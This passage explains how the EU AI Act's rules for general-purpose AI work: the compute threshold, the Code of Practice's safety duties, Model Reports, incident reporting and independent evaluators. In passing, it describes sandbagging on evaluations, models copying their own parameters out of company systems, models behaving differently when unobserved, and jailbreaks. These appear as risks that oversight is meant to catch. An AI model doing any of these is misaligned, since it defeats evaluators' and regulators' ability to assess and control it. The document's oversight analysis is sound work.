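Over time, more capable models will also be able to stay below a fixed threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. Distillation adds to the problem, as does compute spent when people use a model, which allows it to reason for longer before it answers. This extra compute can improve the answers considerably, but it doesn't count towards the threshold.

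These objections are reasons to lower the threshold, but the growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, or tenfold in less than two years. When the European Commission published *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). A fixed threshold can therefore include older models that are no longer near the frontier and miss newer, efficient ones that are.

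Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 or so most advanced models and the AI Office can examine each one properly. They also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. They acknowledge that the right level depends on the purpose. The threshold has to rise with the frontier to give a supervisor early warning of new capabilities, but it has to fall if the aim is to cover every model above a given level of ability.

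A higher threshold makes sense if the AI Office can assess only a few models well. But it would exempt every model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP from the automatic rule, so the Commission would have to designate any dangerous ones individually. The case for raising the threshold would be much stronger if the Commission had first worked out how to designate models below it.

In 2025, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for a different reason, to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief national governments on an update that September. A review of the threshold was still among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi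 found that the Commission had not committed to a change.

The Digital Omnibus did not change the threshold. It is still 10²⁵ in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The Commission can amend the figure by delegated act, without a new law.

There is no sign that the guidelines have been revised either. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offered only the July 2025 version in May 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the original figures in late August. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a misprint for 2025.

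To look for alternatives, the JRC ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, in close collaboration with the AI Office. The pool produced six studies. Besides compute and modified models, they cover how to recognise a GPAI model, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can contribute, and how to use a model's reach as a criterion. The JRC's editors caution that many of these problems have no widely accepted solution and that the proposals are the experts' own. Capability tests measure what the law is meant to address more directly than compute does, but they work best on a finished model, so they are better suited to correcting a classification than to replacing the early warning that compute gives.

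### How a wrong classification would come to light

A provider could understate its compute, by mistake or on purpose. The simplest check is to compare the results of the two estimation methods. The smaller model in the example should need about 3.5 million chip-hours on H100s running at half their peak speed. If the provider's records showed seven million, either the chips had run very inefficiently or the provider had left some of the training out of its estimate. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates. The Commission currently asks for one figure and an explanation of the method, so it would need more information to make the comparison.

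A provider might also fail to declare a model at all. The AI Office could look for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report, and keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners. Cloud companies can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses, but it is unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand those records. The study also calls for protected channels for whistleblowers, because employees may know more than anyone outside. Comprehensive checks are probably not feasible without new laws or international agreements, according to the study.

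Outsiders can most easily estimate the training compute of models whose parameters are public. Anyone can download such a model and count its parameters, and if the developer has also disclosed the number of training tokens, they can use the formula to get a first estimate within minutes. Outsiders usually have neither number for a closed model. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office if they suspect an infringement, but they must give reasons.

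An audit of compute would not reveal a highly capable model that falls below the compute threshold, because its provider's figures would be correct. Researchers who test the model and companies that use it are most likely to notice its capabilities from its behaviour. If their findings reach the Scientific Panel, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert.

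## What developers of the most capable models must do and report

Article 55 of the Act sets out four extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. The non-profit Partnership on AI summarises them as evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity.

These duties are broad and do not specify how much testing is enough or how soon a company must report an incident. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds this detail in ten commitments, each divided into more specific measures. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of the drafters, reproduces the full text.

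### Who wrote the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) reports more than 1,000 participants and four versions of the text. Nine of the 13 experts, including Yoshua Bengio, were responsible for the Safety and Security chapter. They worked on it for nine months and took comments from AI companies, civil society and other experts.

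The nine drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter, which helps explain why it is so demanding. In a statement published with the Code, they asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. Many of the measures also require "state-of-the-art" methods, which will change over time.

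### Who has signed, and what a signature changes

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice, in early August 2025. In September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, with no explanation for the drop. The 21 signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms, and the Safety and Security chapter applies to them only if they provide a model with systemic risk.

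xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appears separately on the list because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

Neither Meta nor DeepSeek is on the list. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign. In July 2026 it announced that it would sign a different code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That code has no bearing on Article 55.

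The European Commission promised "streamlined compliance" to companies that sign the GPAI Code of Practice (*AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories can point to the Code when the AI Office asks how they meet the Act, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. But the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity", so the Commission cannot use that power to extend the Code beyond its signatories.

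*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties and can use other appropriate methods to show that it meets them. For a model with systemic risk, Meta would need its own evidence that it had tested the model, assessed and reduced the risks, secured the model and prepared to report incidents. The obvious way to present this evidence is to compare Meta's measures with the Code's, point by point, since the AI Office will know the Code well. Signatories also have reason to explain their measures. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code.

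### The Framework

Suppose that the model-maker in the invented case has signed the Code and plans to train the larger model from the previous section. It notifies the Commission on 1 February 2027 and wants to release the model on 1 September. The main deadlines are then as follows:

| Date | What the company must have done by then |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Confirmed its Safety and Security Framework |
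| 8 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the unredacted Framework, if it confirmed it on 1 March |
| 1 September 2027 | Completed a full risk assessment and given the AI Office a Model Report |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated the Model Report, if the model is still among its most capable |
| 1 September 2028 | Checked whether the Framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it |

The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in all its models. It must state the company's criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards the company will need as models become more dangerous, and the roles responsible. It must also explain whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model.

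The company starts testing before training has finished. In the Framework, it sets "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, based on measures such as time, training compute or the number of people with access. For example, it might run a set of automated tests each time the compute used in training doubles.

The Framework must also include a forecast for each risk that the company divides into tiers. The company estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. For example, if they have reached at most the second tier for cyberattacks, it must estimate when one of its models will reach the third. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions and explain how uncertain the forecast is. The AI Office can use these forecasts to plan ahead, for instance by finding specialists before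 a model requires them.

Companies may base the forecasts on surveys or on estimates they produce together. They already have a forum in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories established and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members. The Taskforce is meant to help companies apply the Code consistently, which is especially important for forecasts because the AI Office cannot combine the companies' dates into an industry-wide forecast if each company defines its tiers differently.

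### Finding and measuring the risks

Before release, the company must complete a full assessment, which begins with a list of risks. The Code requires every signatory to consider four:

- CBRN: the model could make it much easier to carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or make such an attack much worse.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
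- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. The company has more discretion here because it decides which of these risks its model poses.

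For each risk on its list, the company writes scenarios, such as a biology graduate using the model to plan the production of a pathogen. The company then gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as research papers, past incidents and interviews with experts. It uses this information to design the evaluations, which can include written questions, practical tasks, red-teaming and "uplift studies", in which researchers measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help.

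A model can appear safer than it is if the testers do not try hard enough. The Code therefore requires testers to use tools, more reasoning time or extra training to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. They must also guard against "sandbagging", when a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms. Testers need enough computing power, access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well.

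Finally, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The Code allows either figures or a label such as "moderate". This flexibility reflects how little data exists on events such as an AI-assisted pandemic, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The company uses risk tiers to help decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must define tiers for all four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The company then explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail.

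Suppose that the company's second tier for biological weapons begins when a model solves 50% of the problems in a difficult laboratory test. After earlier models were released, better tools and longer reasoning raised their scores by up to 15 percentage points. If the company uses those 15 points as its safety margin, it must treat any model that scores 35% or more as having reached the second tier. The new model scores 38%, so it needs the second tier's safeguards.

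The company can go ahead only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company that finds an unacceptable risk halfway through training cannot simply finish and keep the model for its own staff.

### Safeguards

Safety mitigations make the model less likely to cause harm. They include filtering training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, and initially limiting access to vetted customers. The company chooses which mitigations to combine, but the combination must withstand attempts to get round it, such as "jailbreaking" the model with cleverly worded requests.

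How a company releases a model affects which safeguards will work. If users can reach the model only through the company's own servers, the company can monitor them and cut off access. If the company publishes the parameters, anyone can run a copy without monitoring and try to train it to stop refusing requests. A provider of an open model therefore has to rely much more on what it did before release.

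Security mitigations protect the model from theft and sabotage. At a minimum, the company must plan for insiders and for a criminal group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the attack. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy its own parameters out of the company's systems. The minimum does not include foreign intelligence services. The company judges for itself which other attackers to expect, and must plan for those too.

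The Code lists protections such as encrypting the model's parameters, registering every device that stores them and limiting the number of people with access to them. A company can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from it.

### The Model Report

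The company puts the results of all this work into a Safety and Security Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it. The report must contain:

- a description of the model and how it should behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions that it receives before a conversation begins;
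- the reasons why the company considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results that help explain the risks, with the methods and at least five randomly chosen samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and the limitations of those safeguards;
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months;
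- any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release, or by 22 September 2027 in the example. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any information about major changes in the risks.

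If the company later gives the model new tools or trains it further in a way that seriously weakens the case that the model is safe, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report after unplanned events, such as an incident with a similar model or the discovery that a test was unreliable. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable model will follow within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

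To claim that status, a company must show that its model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". The model then needs less reporting and no external evaluation. This saves work on small variants of a model that the company has already examined. However, a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment.

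The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of the Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

### After release

The company must keep monitoring the model once people are using it. It can collect complaints, pay people who find flaws, look for signs of misuse on public forums and analyse usage data in ways that protect privacy. It must also give external evaluators free access for their own research, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

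Serious incidents have their own deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
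| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A company must report as soon as it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm, directly or indirectly, even if it has no proof. The report goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

Suppose the company learns on 4 October 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network. It must send a first report by 9 October, with the dates, the harm, the chain of events and its response. If the attack also did irreversible damage to the hospital's operations, the deadline is 6 October. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If it resolves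 the incident on 15 November, the final report is due by 14 January 2028.

The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its model badly can report incidents late without missing a deadline. The Code tries to prevent this by requiring companies to search police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for customers and others to report problems. Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, have no reporting deadline, but the company may still have to update its Model Report or reassess its Framework after one.

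### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code also sets rules for the company's own organisation. Commitment 8 requires it to allocate four responsibilities, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy "risk culture", in which employees can challenge decisions without fear of retaliation. The Code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

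| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, who reports to the board on whether the system works |

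Separating the roles in the second and third rows matters most when people disagree about whether to release a model. The head of product manages the model's risks but also wants it to reach customers, while the chief risk officer monitors the same risks without being responsible for sales.

In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of these rules that covers how Commitment 8 should be interpreted and what providers should do first. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of the rules, takes account of general principles of EU law such as proportionality, and compares the rules with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the allocation of the four responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. It recommends priorities for implementing each of the three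 measures in Commitment 8 and includes a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities.

The checklist should help a company that has never had a chief risk officer or an internal audit team. The AI Office can also use it to compare Frameworks on the same points. However, legal analysis cannot establish whether these structures make AI companies safer, and the comparison with other industries is only indirect evidence that they do.

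### Companies set their own limits

The main criticism of the chapter is that developers largely define their own risk tiers. The Code specifies four risks that developers must assess and the steps for assessing them, but not the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. A company can avoid extra costs and delays by setting that point higher.

That choice can determine whether a model needs stronger safeguards, as the invented laboratory test shows. If the company had started its second tier at 60% instead of 50%, with the same 15-point margin, the line would have been at 45%. The new model's score of 38% would have been below that line, so the company could have released it without the stronger safeguards, even though it would have been just as dangerous.

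There are good reasons to let developers propose the limits, but someone else still needs to check them. The methods for measuring these risks are still developing, as the Code acknowledges, and a limit fixed in 2025 might have been tied to a test that models later mastered or that turned out to measure the wrong thing. Developers also know their models best.

The Code has no formal procedure for the AI Office to reject a Framework it finds inadequate, and a Framework takes effect without the Office's approval. To challenge one, the Office would have to argue that the company had failed to justify its tiers as the Code requires, or had breached Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can demand documents to check compliance and, if they are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Following the Code is not conclusive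 evidence of compliance, so a company cannot prove that it complies just by pointing to its own Framework.

This check works only if the AI Office has its own view of where the limits should be. The Frameworks themselves may be its best source for forming that view. The Office receives them from every signatory that provides a model with systemic risk, so it can ask a company why its tier for biological weapons begins so much later than its competitors'. Comparing Frameworks will not help if all the companies set their limits too high.

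### How to read a Model Report

A reader should first check whether a test result could show that a model had reached the next tier. "The model solves half of the problems in this test" can be checked, but "the model gives substantial help to attackers" is too vague. Comparing the current Framework with earlier versions also helps, since companies must record every change and the reason for it. A company that raised a tier's threshold shortly before a model would have reached it needs a very good explanation.

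The value of a test result also depends on how hard the company tried to find dangerous abilities. A low score means little if the testers used a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests, gave it no tools or had only a few days. A strong report describes these conditions and, where it makes sense, compares the results with those of human experts. It also shows how much the score rose when the testers put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they stopped, the model can probably do more than the report suggests.

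The random samples are a useful check on the scores. Reading five conversations can reveal that the model misunderstood the task or that a software fault cut its answers short. In either case, a low score would not be evidence of safety. The samples will not prove that an evaluation was sound, but the AI Office can ask for more if something looks wrong.

In its reasons for releasing the model, the company should give the size of the safety margin and explain how it arrived at it. It should also name specific events that would change its decision, such as the publication of a method for bypassing its safeguards. A weak report mentions a margin without giving its size, or promises only to "monitor developments". The report should also list the limitations of the safeguards. Every known method has some, so if a report lists none, the company either left them out or did not look for them.

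Claims that a model is similar to an earlier one deserve particular attention, because they can remove the need for an external evaluation. Their credibility depends partly on when the company last fully assessed the earlier model and whether the new one has tools or abilities that the benchmarks would miss.

Finally, the Framework should show who could have stopped the release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) offers criteria for this, including an executive risk officer with sufficient resources, an internal audit function and a board committee that oversees decisions involving risk. Another criterion is a mechanism for further analysis when new risks are found after release. If the Framework names such people but the Model Report never mentions their views on the release, the reader cannot tell whether anyone consulted them. The AI Office is entitled to ask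 about this because the Code requires the company to describe how it made the decision.

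## Outside evaluators engaged by the developers

A Model Report is based mostly on tests that a company runs on its own model. Appendix 3.5 of the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter, which Zacherl reproduces, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model in addition to the company's own staff. The appendix adds detail to Measure 3.2, the Code's general measure on model evaluations, and applies to each systemic risk separately. A company might therefore engage one organisation to test for biological weapons risks and another for cyberattack risks.

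The Act itself obliges providers to evaluate their models, under Article 55, but does not specify who must do it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. A provider that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its own tests are enough. The AI Office would probably resist that argument, since the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes external evaluators as a key element in assessing and reducing systemic risks under Article 55(1)(b).

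The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says external evaluators can help confirm that a company's internal tests measure the relevant capabilities and that its findings are robust.

### What the evaluator must get

Appendix 3.4 entitles external evaluators to the same kinds of access, computing power and time (normally at least 20 business days) as the company's own testers. They must also get information, such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results, and engineering help, partly so that software faults don't make the model look less capable than it is.

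Besides sending a model questions, evaluators may need to read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) or see its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). This access helps them detect sandbagging, because they can't easily tell from the answers alone whether a model lacks an ability or is hiding it. NPR quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

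The company must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise it could train the model on the questions, and a later good score on the same test would mean very little. Evaluators must have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The company can run background checks on people who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters.

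Many of these entitlements depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the company interprets first. The 20 business days are the most concrete part, and they require early planning. In the invented case, the model-maker wants to release its model on 1 September 2027. To give an evaluator 20 business days, it must hand over the model by 4 August, ignoring public holidays. If it first holds a 20-business-day public call for evaluators, the call must open by 7 July. This schedule leaves no time to negotiate a contract or fix anything the evaluator finds, so the company should start looking for an evaluator in the spring.

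### The two exceptions

A "similarly safe or safer" model needs no external evaluation for the risk in question. To claim that status, the company must meet three conditions:

- it does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small increases that don't materially affect the risk;
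- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Suppose the model-maker later releases a cheaper version of its model that scores 30% on the laboratory test, compared with 38% for the original, but is better at finding software flaws. The company could skip the external evaluation for biological weapons but would need one for cyberattacks. If it also gave the cheaper version a tool for ordering laboratory supplies, the lower score would no longer be enough to justify skipping the biological evaluation, because the tool might create a new route to harm.

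The company makes the comparison itself. A mistake in assessing the reference model could carry over to every model that relies on it. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The other exception applies when a company cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The company must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the missing evidence when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how large that allowance should be.

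In the invented laboratory test, the company's second tier starts at 50%. Its usual margin of 15 points puts the line at 35%, so a model that scores 33% falls just below it. If the company allowed for the lack of outside testing by widening the margin to 20 points, the line would drop to 30% and the model would need the second tier's safeguards.

A company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little time or access, so the AI Office should ask what terms the company offered and who rejected them before accepting the exception. Smaller companies can ask the Office for support or resources to meet the requirement.

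### Who counts as qualified and independent

Appendix 3.5 requires evaluators to have significant expertise in the risk, as well as experience testing models. The AI Office sought outside advice on making these requirements more precise through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June. The call asked for people who had carried out high-quality evaluations of systemic risks or had a strong record of work on how to govern them. It covered only evaluators that providers engage, not the experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to test a model.

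The AI Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July. The Office presented a proposal there and published a report on 21 October. The Office aims to develop and communicate at least parts of a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

The European Commission wants evaluators to know the relevant field, such as virology or cybersecurity, and to be able to test models for systemic risk. It also wants them to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

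Participants gave positive feedback overall, but they raised questions and concerns and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the report, but describes its answers as current views that may change as the field develops. Companies therefore cannot yet treat the criteria as settled. Some of the participating organisations may be candidates for scoring, which could give them both practical knowledge of the problem and an interest in the result.

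Financial independence is difficult to score because a client's money can influence an evaluator without any improper agreement. Suppose the model-maker engages a biosecurity laboratory with 12 employees and an annual income of €3 million, of which €1.8 million comes from the model-maker. The criteria might apply as follows:

| Criterion | The laboratory's position | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Most of its scientists have doctorates in virology | Strong |
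| Evaluation skills | It designed a published test that other evaluators use | Strong |
| Managerial independence | It shares no owners or directors with the model-maker | Strong |
| Financial independence | It earns 60% of its income from the model-maker | Weak |
| Operational independence | The model-maker controls its access to the model and can shorten the test | Doubtful |

The first two assessments follow the Code's own examples of relevant qualifications, which include having a doctorate and having designed a widely used evaluation method. The fourth is the main problem. If the developer dislikes the findings and ends the contract, the laboratory loses more than half its income and probably several employees. Even if its director never changes a result, they might soften the wording or agree to leave out a test that would annoy the developer.

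Much would depend on how the AI Office combined the scores. If it gave the laboratory 9 out of 10 for each of the first three criteria, 2 for financial independence and 4 for operational independence, the average would be a seemingly respectable 6.6. If the Office required at least 5 on every criterion, the laboratory would fail. A minimum for each criterion is safer, because expertise in virology does not reduce an evaluator's dependence on its client.

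The laboratory could improve its position without growing. A contract that guaranteed payment for several years, whatever the findings, would reduce the income it could lose over a single unwelcome report. A right to publish its results and a test length fixed in advance would also help. But the laboratory would still need the developer's goodwill to renew the contract.

### When the test is too short

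SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to NPR, SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Four days is a fifth of the Code's 20 business days.

SecureBio disclosed these conditions under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted. AEF-1 includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest, and notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Companies usually publish evaluation results in a "system card" when they release a model, but the card can contain little detail about how the evaluators obtained the results. Without SecureBio's disclosure, a reader might have seen only that an outside specialist had tested the model.

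The case does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitments under the Code. The Code gives 20 days as an example rather than a fixed minimum, and SecureBio may not have been the only outsider to test the model for biological risks. But a narrower assessment leaves some abilities untested, and the lack of findings about those abilities is not evidence of safety. OpenAI should be able to explain to the AI Office why four days were enough, or what other evidence made up for the shorter assessment.

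Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. He expects the problem to get worse.

Limited access is a separate problem from limited time, since more days with a model would not help an evaluator who needed to read its reasoning but could see only its answers. METR, a non-profit that tests how well models can work autonomously, called its April 2025 report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini a "preliminary evaluation". The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites that report in arguing that evaluators need deeper access to models.

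Even a long test with full access has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply outside the settings where researchers test a model. He still sees value in the tests, and believes there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

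### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluation places independent evaluators inside a model provider for an extended period, with employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. They can follow a model through its development instead of receiving it shortly before release. They can also examine models the provider uses only internally, which ordinary external tests may never reach.

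The idea of embedded evaluators gained support in 2026 after AI agents attacked the websites of businesses and governments during tests of their hacking abilities. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators and committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. NPR described him more cautiously as interested in such an arrangement.

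Anthropic announced the first partnership of this kind in mid-September, with the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, the companies did not address this possible conflict of interest in their press releases. At the end of the month, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a document at the White House that included a pledge, also voluntary, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

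Days after the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an industry group for evaluators. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want companies to

- choose evaluators that have no other significant business with them and whose pay does not depend on the findings;
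- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements;
- allow evaluators to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with only limited and temporary redactions;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding;
- give them the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

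Accenture's arrangement appears to conflict with the first condition, unless its other work for Anthropic is too small to count as significant. Several of the letter's signatories also have an interest in the matter, since they run evaluation organisations that could win such contracts. But the conditions would restrict those organisations too, and are specific enough for an outsider to check.

On 27 November, the AI Office asked for proposals on how to carry out embedded evaluations, in the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027. It planned to combine the proposals in a discussion document. Its questions included what access evaluators should have to training data, internal logs and incident records, and whether they should stay permanently or return at intervals. It also asked who should grade the evaluators, and suggested that this could be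 a regulator such as the AI Office.

The AI Office also asks when a provider could justify removing material from a published report or delaying its release, and how the report could show whether the missing material affects its conclusions. An embedded evaluator may see far more than it can publish. If it cannot reveal that the provider refused access to an important system, the public may trust the result more than it should.

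Working inside the company also makes it harder for evaluators to stay independent. Evaluators who spend a year with the same colleagues may begin to share their assumptions or hope for a job at the company. The European Commission suggests discussing cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators. Both would help, but rotation quickly uses up the few experienced evaluators in the field.

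### Few evaluators, and most of them dependent

Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom campaigns for laws on independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, added that people with the necessary expertise have probably had contact with AI companies during their careers. A rule against all personal connections to these companies could exclude many of those experts.

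METR has disclosed that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products, but it still depends on developers for access that only they can give. It has acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. Some of the people involved in its evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and METR shares a research centre with employees of AI developers. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest, and its openness lets readers judge these ties for themselves.

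Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. California has passed laws on standards for independent verification organisations and on a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the laws, said evaluators' contracts with the companies they test can create a conflict of interest.

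Regulation could also make matters worse if it gives weak evaluations official approval. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company could point to its evaluator's high score even if it had given that evaluator only four days and a narrow task. The AI Office would need to judge the conditions of each test as well as the organisation that carried it out.

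Strict standards could also lead to less external evaluation, because the Code's second exception lets companies release models without any if they can find nobody suitable. More companies could truthfully claim this if the AI Office disqualified every evaluator with financial or personal ties to a developer. But the word "independent" would mean little if the Office ignored such ties altogether.

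A graded system handles this better than a single pass mark, provided that a very low independence score still disqualifies an evaluator. The AI Office could accept a skilled evaluator with moderate ties to the developer, but give the evaluator's reassuring findings less weight than its unfavourable ones, which the evaluator had a financial reason to avoid.

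## The Scientific Panel and its power to raise an alert

Article 68 of the Act provides for the Scientific Panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The Commission chooses the panel's members, whereas developers choose, and often pay, the external evaluators who test their models.

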